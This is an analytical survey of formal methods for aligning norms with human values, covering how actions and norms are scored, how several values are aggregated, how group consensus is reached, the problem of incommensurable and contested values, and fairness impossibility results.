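| Action | Civility, if performed | Civility, if omitted | Timeliness, if performed | Timeliness, if omitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean up garbage in front | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean up all garbage in sight | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Kick garbage aside | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

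If p is the score for performing an action and q the score for omitting it, an obligation to perform it scores (p − q)/2 and a prohibition scores (q − p)/2. A permission gets a fraction of the obligation's score, which the designer chooses and which is 1 in the example. Obliging agents to clean up the garbage in front of them scores 0.4 for civility and −0.5 for timeliness. If civility counts twice as much as timeliness, the total is 0.3. An obligation to clean up everything in sight scores 0, and permission to kick garbage scores −1, so the method selects the first obligation.

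Two functions can distinguish a favour from a duty. Cleaning up someone else's garbage earns praise, but walking past it earns no blame. However, the formula for norms uses only the difference between the two scores, so it can rate forcing people to do a favour as highly as forcing them to do their duty. For example, an obligation scores 0.4 both for an action that scores 0.8 if performed and 0 if omitted, and for one that scores 0 if performed and −0.8 if omitted.

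The rule about the product was meant to exclude positive scores for both an action and its opposite, but it also excludes moral dilemmas within a single value. Suppose Ann has promised to meet Ben and has also promised Carl that she won't. Someone might score both meeting Ben and staying away at −0.5 for keeping promises. The product is +0.25, so the definition doesn't allow these scores.

Action scores can treat gifts and theft differently even when they lead to the same distribution of property. Each action in the model has conditions that must hold, so surgery with consent and surgery without it can have different scores. But if the patient consented yesterday, today's conditions have to include a record of that consent. Scoring actions makes rights easier to express, but a fixed score for each action and its conditions can express turn-taking only if the conditions record whose turn it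 is.

### The European survey

Serramia and colleagues illustrate their method with the European Values Study, a survey that has covered up to 47 countries and regions. They use answers from 2017 to choose rules on adoption by homosexual couples and on justified divorce in Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic.

The two values are religion and permissiveness, weighted by the shares of respondents who consider religion important and unimportant in their lives, respectively. Adoption scores are based on how far each group agrees that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and divorce scores on how far each group thinks divorce can be justified. The method recommends permitting both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. For adoption in Sweden, the calculation is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61, or about 0.56. The printed weights are meant to be shares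 of respondents but add up to 1.05. This doesn't affect the recommendation, since permission would have a positive score with any weights.

The example works as a calculation but does little to show what scoring by values adds. If a group's score is its average answer, then weighting the two groups by size gives the average answer of all respondents, so the policymaker could have asked everyone about adoption and divorce and skipped the values. In Albania, both actions get negative scores under "permissiveness", because the scores measure the opinions of people who don't consider religion important, not what permissiveness implies.

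### Must outcomes test the scores?

Montes and Sierra, who test norms by their outcomes, object that earlier work by Serramia's group linked norms to values "without further justification". They think this assumes a deontological view, on which norms are right or wrong in themselves. The 2023 model partly addresses the objection by deriving a norm's score from judgements about the action it regulates, but those judgements still come from the designer or a survey. Serramia and colleagues, however, call their approach "inherently utilitarian", which gives some support to Dreier's view that these labels matter less than people think.

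One reply is that Montes and Sierra also supply a judgement without testing it. Their simulations show how often evaders end up in the poorest fifth, but they don't show that fairness means evaders ending up there. For some values, the final distribution of wealth is also the wrong evidence. For example, a ban on theft respects property because it forbids taking what belongs to others, even if it leaves the distribution unchanged.

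The objection is still a good one where people may not obey. The formula scores an obligation by the action it requires, whether or not anyone performs that action. Suppose 100 agents come across garbage. Without a rule, 60 clean it up and 40 kick it aside. Cleaning up scores 0.8 for civility and kicking scores −1, so the average is (60 × 0.8 − 40)/100 = 0.08. If an obligation annoys people so much that only 50 clean up and 50 kick, the average falls to −0.10, although the obligation itself scores 0.4 for civility.

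A designer can combine the two approaches by scoring actions and then simulating how often agents perform them under each rule. The simulation tests whether a ban on theft reduces theft, and the designer can score theft as wrong regardless of who ends up with the money.

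## Combining the scores of several values

Rules that punish tax evaders may leave a society less equal, so a designer who cares about both equality and fairness must weigh one against the other. Montes and Sierra do this using an aggregation function, which takes a state's scores for several values and returns one combined score, again between −1 and +1. The designer can then search for the rules with the highest average combined score.

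### Means, minimums and products

The most familiar aggregation function is the weighted mean. A designer can also take the lowest score or multiply the scores. The table applies all three methods to the same pairs of scores, with equal weights for the mean. The product column uses Montes and Sierra's version, which is negative when both scores are negative.

| Equality | Fairness | Mean | Minimum | Product |
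| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 |

With the mean, a gain in equality makes up for an equal loss in fairness, however unfair the society already is. The minimum allows no such compensation, so when fairness is −0.1, raising equality from −0.1 to 0.9 leaves the combined score at −0.1. When both scores are positive, the product allows more compensation than the minimum but less than the mean. For a given sum, the product is highest when the scores are equal, but raising either score always increases it.

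The methods also place different requirements on the scales. The mean requires comparable units, though the zero point can be arbitrary. The product requires a meaningful zero but no common unit, since doubling every equality score doesn't change which state has the highest product. The minimum requires both comparable units and a meaningful zero, because it compares the level of equality directly with the level of fairness.

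### A product with the sign reversed

With x for the equality score and y for the fairness score, Montes and Sierra combine the two as

F = −xy if x and y are both negative, and F = xy otherwise

They call this a demanding position, since F is high only when the state promotes both values strongly. They reverse the sign because two scores of −0.9 would otherwise combine to +0.81, a better result than two scores of +0.5 would give.

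The reversal fixes that case, but improving equality can still lower the combined score. When fairness is −0.1, the combined score is −0.01 if equality is −0.1, 0 if equality is 0, and −0.09 if equality is 0.9. In an unfair society, the combined score is therefore highest when equality is exactly neutral. A score of 0 for one value also makes the combined score 0 regardless of the other, so if fairness is 0, perfect equality and the worst possible inequality get the same combined score.

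In the published results, for example, the simulated tax society averages 0.34 for equality and −0.59 for fairness under the baseline rules. The best rules for equality score higher on both values, averaging 0.95 and −0.28, but their average combined score is lower, at −0.26 compared with −0.22 for the baseline.

The same defect may explain a result that surprised Montes and Sierra. When they divided the credit for the best combined score among the four norms, tax collection got 0.00, although the rules tax four of the five wealth groups at more than half of their wealth. If collection is the first norm added to the baseline, evaders pay nothing and fairness stays negative, so any gain in equality counts against the total. These losses could cancel the gains from adding collection after the other norms. (The printed credits add up to 0.83, while the paper gives their sum as 0.88, so at least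 one number seems to be wrong.)

A small change would remove the defect. The function

F = √((1 + x)(1 + y)) − 1

also favours balance, but it never falls when either score rises. Scores of −0.1 and −0.1 combine to −0.1, and scores of −0.1 and 0.9 combine to about 0.31. Two neutral scores give 0. One score of −1 still forces the total down to −1, so a designer should use this function only if the worst level of each value really ought to outweigh everything else.

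Multiplying the two scores is less of a problem when searching for the best rules than when comparing bad ones. When both scores are positive, the product rises with each of them, and the best rules that Montes and Sierra found score well above zero for both values.

### The joint results for the tax society

Montes and Sierra ran two searches over both values, equality and fairness. One aimed to maximise the average of the product F, and the other the lower of the two average scores. The table compares the resulting rules, labelled the product rules and the balanced rules respectively, with those from the earlier searches. The last column is the equally weighted mean of the average scores for equality and fairness.

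| Rules | Equality | Fairness | Product | Lower average | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 | −0.59 | −0.13 |
| Equality rules | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.28 | 0.34 |
| Fairness rules | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Product rules | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Balanced rules | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The product of two positive scores below 1 is lower than either score, so a combined score of 0.66 can reflect fairly high scores on both values, even though the single-value searches reached 0.95 and 0.93. Two scores of 0.8, for example, give 0.64. The product rules keep most of what each single-value search achieved, with a Gini index of about 0.145 and 94% of evaders in the poorest fifth.

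The balanced rules score 0.03 higher on equality than the product rules, but 0.14 lower on fairness. Only someone who gives equality more than about 82% of the total weight should prefer the balanced rules. Montes and Sierra concede that these rules may not be much of an improvement.

Under the balanced rules, evaders face a 45% chance of detection and an 85% fine, compared with 31% and 77% under the product rules. Despite these harsher penalties, fewer evaders end up in the poorest fifth. This supports Montes and Sierra's view that the flow of money between wealth groups matters more to the fairness score than penalties aimed at evaders.

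In the plotted sample run, the balanced rules split the society into two groups, one below 50 units of wealth and one above, with all the evaders in the poorer group. The equality score of 0.74 doesn't show this split, because a single broad cluster could have the same Gini index. Someone who thinks of equality as the absence of separate classes would want to see the distribution before choosing the balanced rules over the product rules.

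### Compatible values

Montes and Sierra define values as compatible to degree d under a given set of rules if each value's average score under those rules is at least d. Equality and fairness are compatible to degree 0.74 under the balanced rules but only to degree −0.28 under the equality rules. Compatibility depends on the formulas for the values as well as on the rules, since a more lenient formula for fairness could raise the degree without any change in the society.

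They say an aggregation function preserves compatibility if the average combined score is at least d whenever each value's average score is at least d. A weighted mean always preserves it, because the mean can't be lower than its lowest input score. The product usually doesn't. For example, both values average 0.74 under the balanced rules but the combined score is 0.56, so a reader can't treat the combined score as the level each value reaches.

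Montes and Sierra remark that the balanced rules promote both values equally, although the search didn't require it. One would expect this from maximising the lower average, because if fairness were ahead and a change in the rules could raise equality by giving up some fairness, the change would raise the lower average. When no such change is possible, the method can ignore an improvement in the higher average. It rates averages of 0.74 and 0.90 no higher than 0.74 and 0.74, unless the designer adds a rule for breaking ties.

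Averaging each value's score over the simulated runs and then taking the lower average can give a different result from taking the lower score in each run and then averaging. Suppose half of the runs under rules A end with 0.9 for equality and 0.1 for fairness, and the other half end with the scores reversed. Rules B always give 0.4 for both. Rules A score 0.5 if the averaging is done first and 0.1 if it is done second, while rules B score 0.4 either way, so the order determines which rules rank higher.

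| | Rules A | Rules B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum of the averages | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average of the minimums | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The average of the minimums can never exceed the minimum of the averages, because the lower score in each run is no higher than either score. Montes and Sierra point out the difference and use the minimum of the averages. That minimum suits a designer who will apply the rules to many societies and cares only about the overall level of each value. Rules A are certain to produce a lopsided outcome in a single society, so B is better for someone who wants balance there.

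Correlation between the scores also affects their average product. Under the product rules, the average scores of 0.71 and 0.88 multiply to 0.62, but the average of the products is 0.66, probably because runs that end with more equality also tend to end with more fairness.

### Weighted sums as models of a person

When researchers model how a person trades values against each other, they often use a weighted sum. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* uses positive weights that add up to 1, to keep the model simple and easy to interpret. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a driver for whom efficiency is twice as important as sustainability. A short route through a congested city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The totals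 are

city centre: 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6

motorway: 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4

The driver takes the motorway, although the city route is better for the value the driver considers more important. If the efficiency scores are in hours, converting them to minutes without changing the weights makes the driver choose the city route instead. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn about this dependence on units.

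There is a computational reason to combine scores with a weighted sum. When a route has many steps, a program can combine the values' scores at each step and add up the results, or add up each value's scores over the whole route and combine the totals. A weighted sum gives the same answer either way, so ordinary reinforcement learning can treat the combined score as a single reward. Taking the minimum can give different answers. If two values score 1 and 0 at one step and 0 and 1 at the next, the minimums add up to 0, but the totals are 1 and 1, and their minimum is 1.

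Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a weighted sum limits which value systems an agent can have. Suppose a person chooses between three options that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two values, and prefers the third as a compromise. With weights that add up to 1, at least one weight is 0.5 or more, so one of the extreme options scores at least 0.5, while the compromise scores only 0.45. Choosing the compromise is not a mistake, since no other option is at least as good for both values. But a program that tries to explain the choice with a weighted sum will find no weights that fit.

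This happens because the set of attainable scores is not convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the compromise but isn't attainable. A weighted sum can select only points on the outer edge of the smallest convex shape containing all the attainable scores, and the compromise lies below that edge.

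The tax results come close to this situation. If a designer chooses among the five sets of rules by a weighted sum of their average scores, the fairness rules rank first when the weight on equality is below about 0.31, the product rules from there to 0.82, and the equality rules above 0.83. The balanced rules rank first only between 0.824 and 0.829. If they had averaged 0.73 for both values instead of 0.74, they would not have ranked first under any weights.

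A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each value an expected score of 0.5, which is higher than its score under the compromise. But the outcome is still one of the extremes, which the person wanted to avoid.

A weighted minimum can select the compromise without a lottery. To select a target option with scores a and b, both above −1, the designer maximises the smaller of (1 + x)/(1 + a) and (1 + y)/(1 + b), where x and y are the scores of the option being evaluated. The target gets exactly 1, and another option can get more only if it scores higher on both values. With suitable weights, this method can therefore select any option that no other option beats on both values, even one in a dent.

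### From one person's weights to a group's

Members of a group usually weigh the values differently. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for a consensus that lies as close as possible to all the individual value systems. Let aᵢ be the strength of member i's preference for one value over another, from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for indifference. The consensus c minimises

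(Σ wᵢ |aᵢ − c|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where wᵢ is the member's influence and p is a number of at least 1 that the designer chooses. This is an example of ℓp-regression. The full version adds up the distances for every pair of values, and the same method also combines people's judgements of particular actions.

For a single preference, setting p = 1 gives a median, with half the total influence on each side. Setting p = 2 gives the weighted mean. As p grows without limit, only the largest distance counts, so the consensus ends up halfway between the two most extreme members. If five equally influential members have preferences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the three results are 0.2, 0.34 and 0.5.

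Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian. They apply the method to 34 countries in the European Values Study. They measure each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of respondents who consider religion important. When they weight countries by population, the consensus preference is 0.444 for p = 1 and 0.580 for p = ∞, so permissiveness ranks first under p = 1 and religiosity ranks first under p = ∞.

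The 0.580 figure is exactly halfway between the Czech Republic, at 0.22, and Georgia, at 0.94. The other 32 countries and the population sizes have no effect on it. Here, "egalitarian" means protecting the countries with the most unusual preferences. The word suggests concern for the worst off, but these countries may not be badly off in any other way.

With p = 1, the method also doesn't always determine which value comes first. When every country has equal influence, the published consensus is 0.504, a very slight preference for religiosity. But 17 countries are at 0.48 or below and 17 are at 0.51 or above, so every number between 0.48 and 0.51 minimises the total distance equally well.

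*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to rankings of values. It uses a consultation in which residents of a Dutch municipality each divided 100 points among six energy policies. A value's importance to a resident is the number of points the resident gave to policies for which that value is relevant. In the paper's example, cost-effectiveness gets 100, nature and landscape 90, leadership 80, cooperation 80, and self-determination 70. The resident's written reasons break the tie between leadership and cooperation. The method then aggregates positions in the rankings, so it treats the gap between first and second place as equal to the gap between fourth and fifth, although a ranking contains only the order.

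A consensus close to everyone's weights may still lead to decisions that few people would make. In the two-route example, the driver takes the motorway if efficiency has less than about 73% of the total weight. A driver who gives efficiency 70% therefore makes the same choice as one who gives it 10%, but a different choice from one who gives it 75%. In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) suggest that an aggregation method could instead minimise the distance between the group's decisions and those of its members. They also note that the 2022 paper doesn't study the formal properties of its method.

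*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) abandons the search for a single consensus because it may represent nobody. Each agent states how far it is willing to move, and the program forms groups whose members can all accept a shared value system. The penalty for moving away from a weight is larger when the agent's original weight is high. A shift of 0.1 carries a penalty of 0.04 when the original weight is 0.5, and about 0.016 when it is 0.2.

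In tests on the Dutch and European data, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report much higher individual utilities with several agreements than with a single consensus. Some improvement is inevitable, because several agreements can always fit a varied population at least as well as one, and a separate agreement for each person would fit perfectly. The method is useful when different groups can live under different rules, but a municipality that needs one energy policy still has to choose between the agreements.

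With several people and several values, the order of aggregation can matter too. Suppose Ann scores a state 1 for equality and 0 for fairness, and Ben scores it 0 for equality and 1 for fairness. If the designer takes each person's minimum and then averages over people, the result is 0. Averaging over people first gives 0.5 for each value, so the minimum is 0.5. Sierra and colleagues point out that using the arithmetic mean at both stages avoids this problem. That is convenient, but it doesn't show that the mean is the right rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that even people who accept adding up utilities as an ideal may often do better with non-utilitarian rules in practice.

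### Values without a common measure

All these aggregation functions give every state a single number, but some philosophers think no such number exists when the values are different enough. Their best-known argument is the small-improvement argument. Suppose state A scores 0.9 for equality and 0.3 for fairness, and state B scores 0.3 and 0.9. After careful thought, a judge finds neither state better than the other.

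The judge might mean that A and B are equally good. If so, anything better than A should also be better than B. Let A+ be the same as A, except that its equality score is 0.92. If the judge agrees that A+ is better than A but still doesn't think it is better than B, then A and B were not equally good.

No single scoring function can represent this judge, because giving each state a number forces every pair of states to be ranked or tied. For any function F, F(A) is higher than, lower than, or equal to F(B). If they are equal and F(A+) is higher than F(A), then F(A+) is also higher than F(B).

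A defender of single numbers can reply that one of the states is better, or that they are exactly equal, and the judge can't tell which. This is plausible when the judge lacks information. In the tax society, however, the judge can know everyone's wealth and where every evader ended up, so the judge could only be ignorant of how much the values matter. The defender can also reply that "better" is vague, like "bald", so it is indeterminate which state is better.

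The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that A and B are incomparable. She thinks they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. We can get from the bad sculptor to Michelangelo through a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last. Chang argues that such a small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

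The weak point is the claim about small steps. The same reasoning could be used to conclude that nobody is bald, from the premise that losing a single hair never makes a person bald. If "comparable" has a vague boundary, a series of steps can cross it even though each step looks harmless. Chang's argument needs a reason to think that comparability differs from baldness in this respect.

Sierra and colleagues may concede more than they need to when they accept that consequentialism commits them to commensurable values. Someone can judge rules entirely by their outcomes and still hold that some outcomes are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to others. The commitment comes from combining several scores into one number, so a designer who keeps separate scores for equality and fairness doesn't need to assume they have a common measure.

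### Ranking only where all the functions agree

A designer can represent an incomplete ranking with a set of scoring functions instead of one. One state then ranks above another only if every function gives it a higher score. Suppose the set contains all weighted means that give equality a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.4, state A scores 0.54 and state B scores 0.66. At 0.6, A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.54, so neither state ranks above the other. Raising A's equality score to 0.92 doesn't change this, which matches the judge's view. If A's fairness score instead rises from 0.3 to 0.6, A scores higher than B under every weight in the set.

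This approach also works for uncertain outcomes. One set of rules ranks above another if its expected score is higher under every function. Versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that don't assume a person can compare every pair of lotteries produce a set of utility functions instead of a single one.

An incomplete ranking can be enough to choose an option. Among the five sets of tax rules, the product rules have the highest weighted mean for every weight on equality from 0.4 to 0.6, so the designer doesn't need to pick an exact weight. If the designer widens the range to 0.2–0.6, the fairness rules also become a reasonable choice, but the product rules still rank above the other three sets. If every weight from 0 to 1 is allowed, one option ranks above another only when it scores higher on both values. If the weights 0 and 1 are excluded, an option also ranks above another when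 it scores higher on one value and the same on the other.

The designer still has to defend the limits of the range of weights. A designer who can't say why equality should have a weight of exactly 0.5 may find it just as hard to say why 0.6 is acceptable and 0.61 is not. A set of functions also doesn't distinguish parity from incomparability or vagueness, because in each case the functions rank the states differently.

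A program that may switch between any two unranked states can end up worse off after a sequence of choices. It could move from A+ to B and then from B to A. Neither switch is to a lower-ranked state, but A is worse than A+. The designer can prevent this by forbidding the program to choose anything that ranks below an option it has already given up, so the program has to keep a record of its earlier options.

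## Contested values: when people disagree about the function

Two people who value equality to the same degree may still disagree about which of two societies is more equal. Suppose four people share 120 units of wealth. Under distribution A they hold 12, 24, 36 and 48, and under B they hold 20, 20, 20 and 60. Both distributions have a Gini index of 0.25, so Montes and Sierra's formula, 1 − 2G, gives each a score of 0.5.

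Someone who judges equality by how much the poorest person has will prefer B, where that person has 17% of the wealth instead of 10%. Someone who worries about the richest person's lead will prefer A, where that person has 40% instead of 50%. Both people already know everyone's wealth, so more facts about the distributions won't settle their disagreement.

### Indicator, range, neutral point and weight

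These two judges disagree about the indicator, so they rank the states differently. People can also agree on the indicator and disagree about something else.

Suppose one person scores equality as 1 − 2G and another as 0.5 − G, where G is the Gini index. Both rank all distributions in the same order and treat G = 0.5 as neutral, but perfect equality scores 1 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second. This difference matters only when someone adds the equality score to the score for another value, because the same fall in inequality then counts half as much on the second scale.

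Two people who use 0.2 − G and 0.5 − G disagree only about the neutral point, as Ada and Ben did. Two people may also accept the same scores for equality and fairness but weight them differently, with one giving equality a weight of 0.3 and the other 0.7.

A program can't always tell these disagreements apart by watching what people choose. Someone who scores equality as 1 − 2G and weights it equally with fairness makes the same choices as someone who scores it as 0.5 − G and gives it two thirds of the weight. With y for the fairness score, their totals are

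0.5 × (1 − 2G) + 0.5 × y = 0.5 − G + 0.5y

2/3 × (0.5 − G) + 1/3 × y = 2/3 × (0.5 − G + 0.5y)

The second total is always two thirds of the first, so it ranks every option the same way. To find out whether people disagree about the range or the weight, a designer has to ask them how strongly a particular distribution promotes equality.

### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that people will never stop disputing the proper use of some words, and that this doesn't mean they are confused. His examples include art, democracy and social justice. People praise something when they apply such a concept to it. They can reasonably disagree about how to rank the parts of the achievement it refers to, and the concept can change as circumstances do. Each side also knows that others reject its use of the word.

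Gallie illustrated this with an imaginary bowling championship that teams win by quality of play rather than points. One team relies on speed, another on accuracy, and each team's supporters insist that theirs are the true champions. He added that the parties to a real dispute must all trace the concept back to a shared model, so that they are arguing about the same thing.

It is hard to say what that model would be for equality. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls offers another way to identify the common subject, by distinguishing the concept of justice from conceptions of it. People with rival conceptions can agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties and strike a proper balance between competing claims. They disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

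In Rawls's terms, a scoring function formalises one conception of a value, because the shared concept is too vague to produce a number. Osman and d'Inverno, whose mutual-aid groups meant different things by fairness, say that no account of a value exists apart from the people who hold it. They describe three doctors who all ranked justice first among four values of medical ethics, ahead of avoiding harm, respecting patients' autonomy and doing good. Justice here means an appropriate and fair distribution of benefits, risks and costs. Doctors can accept that definition, rank justice first, and still disagree about which patient should get the last bed in intensive care.

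One could object to Gallie that a long dispute doesn't show that every side is reasonable, since one conception of equality may be correct. But even if one is correct, a designer still has to decide what to do while many thoughtful people reject it.

### Four formulas for equality in one game

Sierra and colleagues tested how much the choice of formula matters in their repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player scores 0, 3, 6 or 9 points per round. They gave four formulas for the value "equality", all from the first player's point of view.

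In the table below, a move changes the first player's total from x to x′ and the second player's from y to y′. I is the gap between the totals divided by the larger total, and I′ is the same quantity after the move. The first player's relative gain is g = (x′ − x)/x′, and h is the second player's. The last three columns show each formula's result for a move that starts with both totals at 6.

| Description | Formula | To (15, 6) | To (12, 12) | To (6, 15) |
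| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers more equality | I − I′ | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Prefers more equality, if own gain is not lower | (1 − I′) × g | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prefers more gain, if equality is not lower | (g − h)/2 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Prefers more gain, regardless of equality | g | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

The formula (g − h)/2 measures success in a competition, which doesn't match its description. It increases as the first player pulls ahead, even though equality falls, and is zero when both players gain the same amount. The formula g doesn't depend on the other player's gain, so it is hard to see as a conception of equality.

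Sierra and colleagues compared three norms. One imposes no tax, and another takes a third of every payoff. The last is a graduated tax that takes nothing from payoffs of 0 and 3, 3 points from a payoff of 6, and 5 from a payoff of 9. It leaves players with 0, 3, 3 or 4 points, so two players who cooperate end up with no more than two who defect. The players choose their actions at random or always make the same choice, so the taxes can't influence their behaviour.

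For each combination of formula, norm and behaviour, the researchers sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds and averaged the first player's preferences over all the moves. When both players chose at random, no formula favoured any norm. The next table gives the published results for two other cases. Each case describes one player's behaviour, and the other player chose at random.

| Formula | First player always cooperates | Second player always defects |
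| --- | --- | --- |
| I − I′ | Graduated tax is best | Graduated tax is best |
| (1 − I′) × g | All tie | Graduated tax is best |
| (g − h)/2 | All tie | Graduated tax is best |
| g | No tax is best, graduated tax is worst | No tax and graduated tax tie, flat tax is worst |

In the first case, a player who wants equality and a player who wants only personal gain rank the norms in opposite orders. However, the results for g conflict with the formula if the players start with no points. With no tax, a player who has 6 points and receives 6 more has a relative gain of 6/12. Under the flat tax, the same player has 4 points and receives 4 more, for a relative gain of 4/8. Both equal 1/2, so the flat tax should tie with no tax.

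The graduated tax should tie as well. A player who always cooperates receives either 0 or one fixed amount, which is 6 without tax, 4 with the flat tax and 3 with the graduated tax. Changing that amount rescales every total without changing any ratio. The same applies when the second player always defects, since the first player then receives either 0 or a fixed amount, which is 3, 2 or 3 respectively.

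Sierra and colleagues don't state the starting totals. If the players began with some points, larger payoffs would produce larger relative gains, which would explain both results for g. But the norms should then also get different scores when the second player always cooperates, and the paper reports a tie in that case.

The result for I − I′ holds up better. Suppose the first player cooperates in all ten rounds and the second in five. Their totals are 30 and 75 without tax, 20 and 50 with the flat tax, and 15 and 35 with the graduated tax. Inequality is 0.6 in the first two cases and about 0.57 in the third. So the best norm depends on the formula, because someone who wants equality should choose the graduated tax, while someone who wants only personal gain should be indifferent. But the effect is tiny, with a difference in alignment of only about 0.003 when spread over ten rounds.

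### Conceptions of fairness that conflict

Sometimes one can prove that no rule will satisfy two rival conceptions of a value. The best-known example comes from programs that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that a program called COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants in Florida as likely to reoffend at almost twice the rate for white defendants. The company behind it replied that defendants with the same risk score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race, which can be true even if ProPublica's claim is also true.

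Alexandra Chouldechova explained why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, known as the base rate. Let v be the program's precision, the share of the people it flags who really do reoffend, and let m be its miss rate, the share of reoffenders it fails to flag. The false-positive rate, the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the program flags anyway, must then be

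p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2.

| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
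| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. A designer could remove this difference and keep the precision equal by flagging far fewer people in the first group, for example 100 correctly and 25 wrongly. Precision there would stay at 80% and the false-positive rate would fall to 5%. But the program would then miss 80% of the reoffenders in that group, compared with 20% in the other, so potential victims would have unequal protection.

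Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. A given score should correspond to the same probability of reoffending in each group, and the average score should be the same in both groups among people who reoffend and also among people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

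Many rival conceptions are easier to reconcile. The judges who disagree about distributions A and B would both give the top score to a society where all four people hold 30 units, so their dispute matters only if the rules can't produce that society. Supporters of equal precision and supporters of equal false-positive rates, by contrast, disagree about which predictions would be ideal.

### Testing a formula against the concept

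Psychologists often measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence, and have developed tests of whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach apply these tests of construct validity to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) and explicitly discuss contested concepts. The same tests also work for the score 1 − 2G.

A measure has face validity if its scores look plausible. The Gini-based scores do at the extremes, where equal holdings score 1 and a society with one owner scores close to −1. Content validity requires a measure to cover everything that belongs to the concept. The Gini index covers wealth but not political power, legal status or opportunity, so it can support only claims about economic equality, which are the only claims Montes and Sierra make.

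A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other accepted measures of the same thing. The Gini index usually does, but it gives A and B the same score, while the poorest person's share and the richest person's share rank them in opposite orders.

The score has more trouble with discriminant validity, which requires a measure not to respond to things it isn't meant to capture. Doubling everyone's wealth leaves the score unchanged, so it passes one version of this test. But suppose everyone holds 10 units of wealth in youth, then 20, then 30, and 40 in old age. At any moment, a society with equally many people at each stage has a Gini index of 0.25 and a score of 0.5, even though everyone's wealth follows the same path over their lifetime. The economist Morton Paglin made this objection in 1975. Someone who thinks people should be equal at every moment would reply that the measure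 is working correctly.

Jacobs and Wallach also ask whether a measure predicts other relevant facts and whether it supports claims that we already have reason to believe. The Gini score passes the second test, because it rises when a government collects a proportional tax and returns the money in equal shares. We can't run the first test in the simulated tax society, because its states don't record facts such as whether the poorest agents could pay for an emergency.

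Another way to test a measure is to see what happens when people use it. In the tax society, the rules that the search found best for equality made most evaders rich. A designer should treat this as a warning, even though the Gini index was measured correctly.

These tests can eliminate poor formulas. The fairness score in the tax society fails on face validity alone, because it averages −0.59 when there is no tax to evade. But Paglin's example shows that the tests can't always settle which conception to use, since people have to know what they mean by equality before they can say whether a formula captures something else.

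### How far people disagree about the same case

Recent rating studies suggest that people often disagree about how a value applies. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 people to rate how strongly posts from the social network X express each of 19 values from an updated version of Schwartz's theory. They collected 32,370 sets of ratings for 5,211 posts, with a median of six people per post.

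One post says that not all disabilities are visible. All its raters agreed that it strongly expresses concern for everyone and doesn't express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read it as a reminder to be humble when judging others. Agreement was low across the dataset, and an off-the-shelf language model agreed with people even less than they agreed with each other. The rating procedure may have increased the disagreement. Raters first marked broad categories of values and then saw only the narrower values within those categories, so a disagreement about one broad category could lead to several about the narrower values in it.

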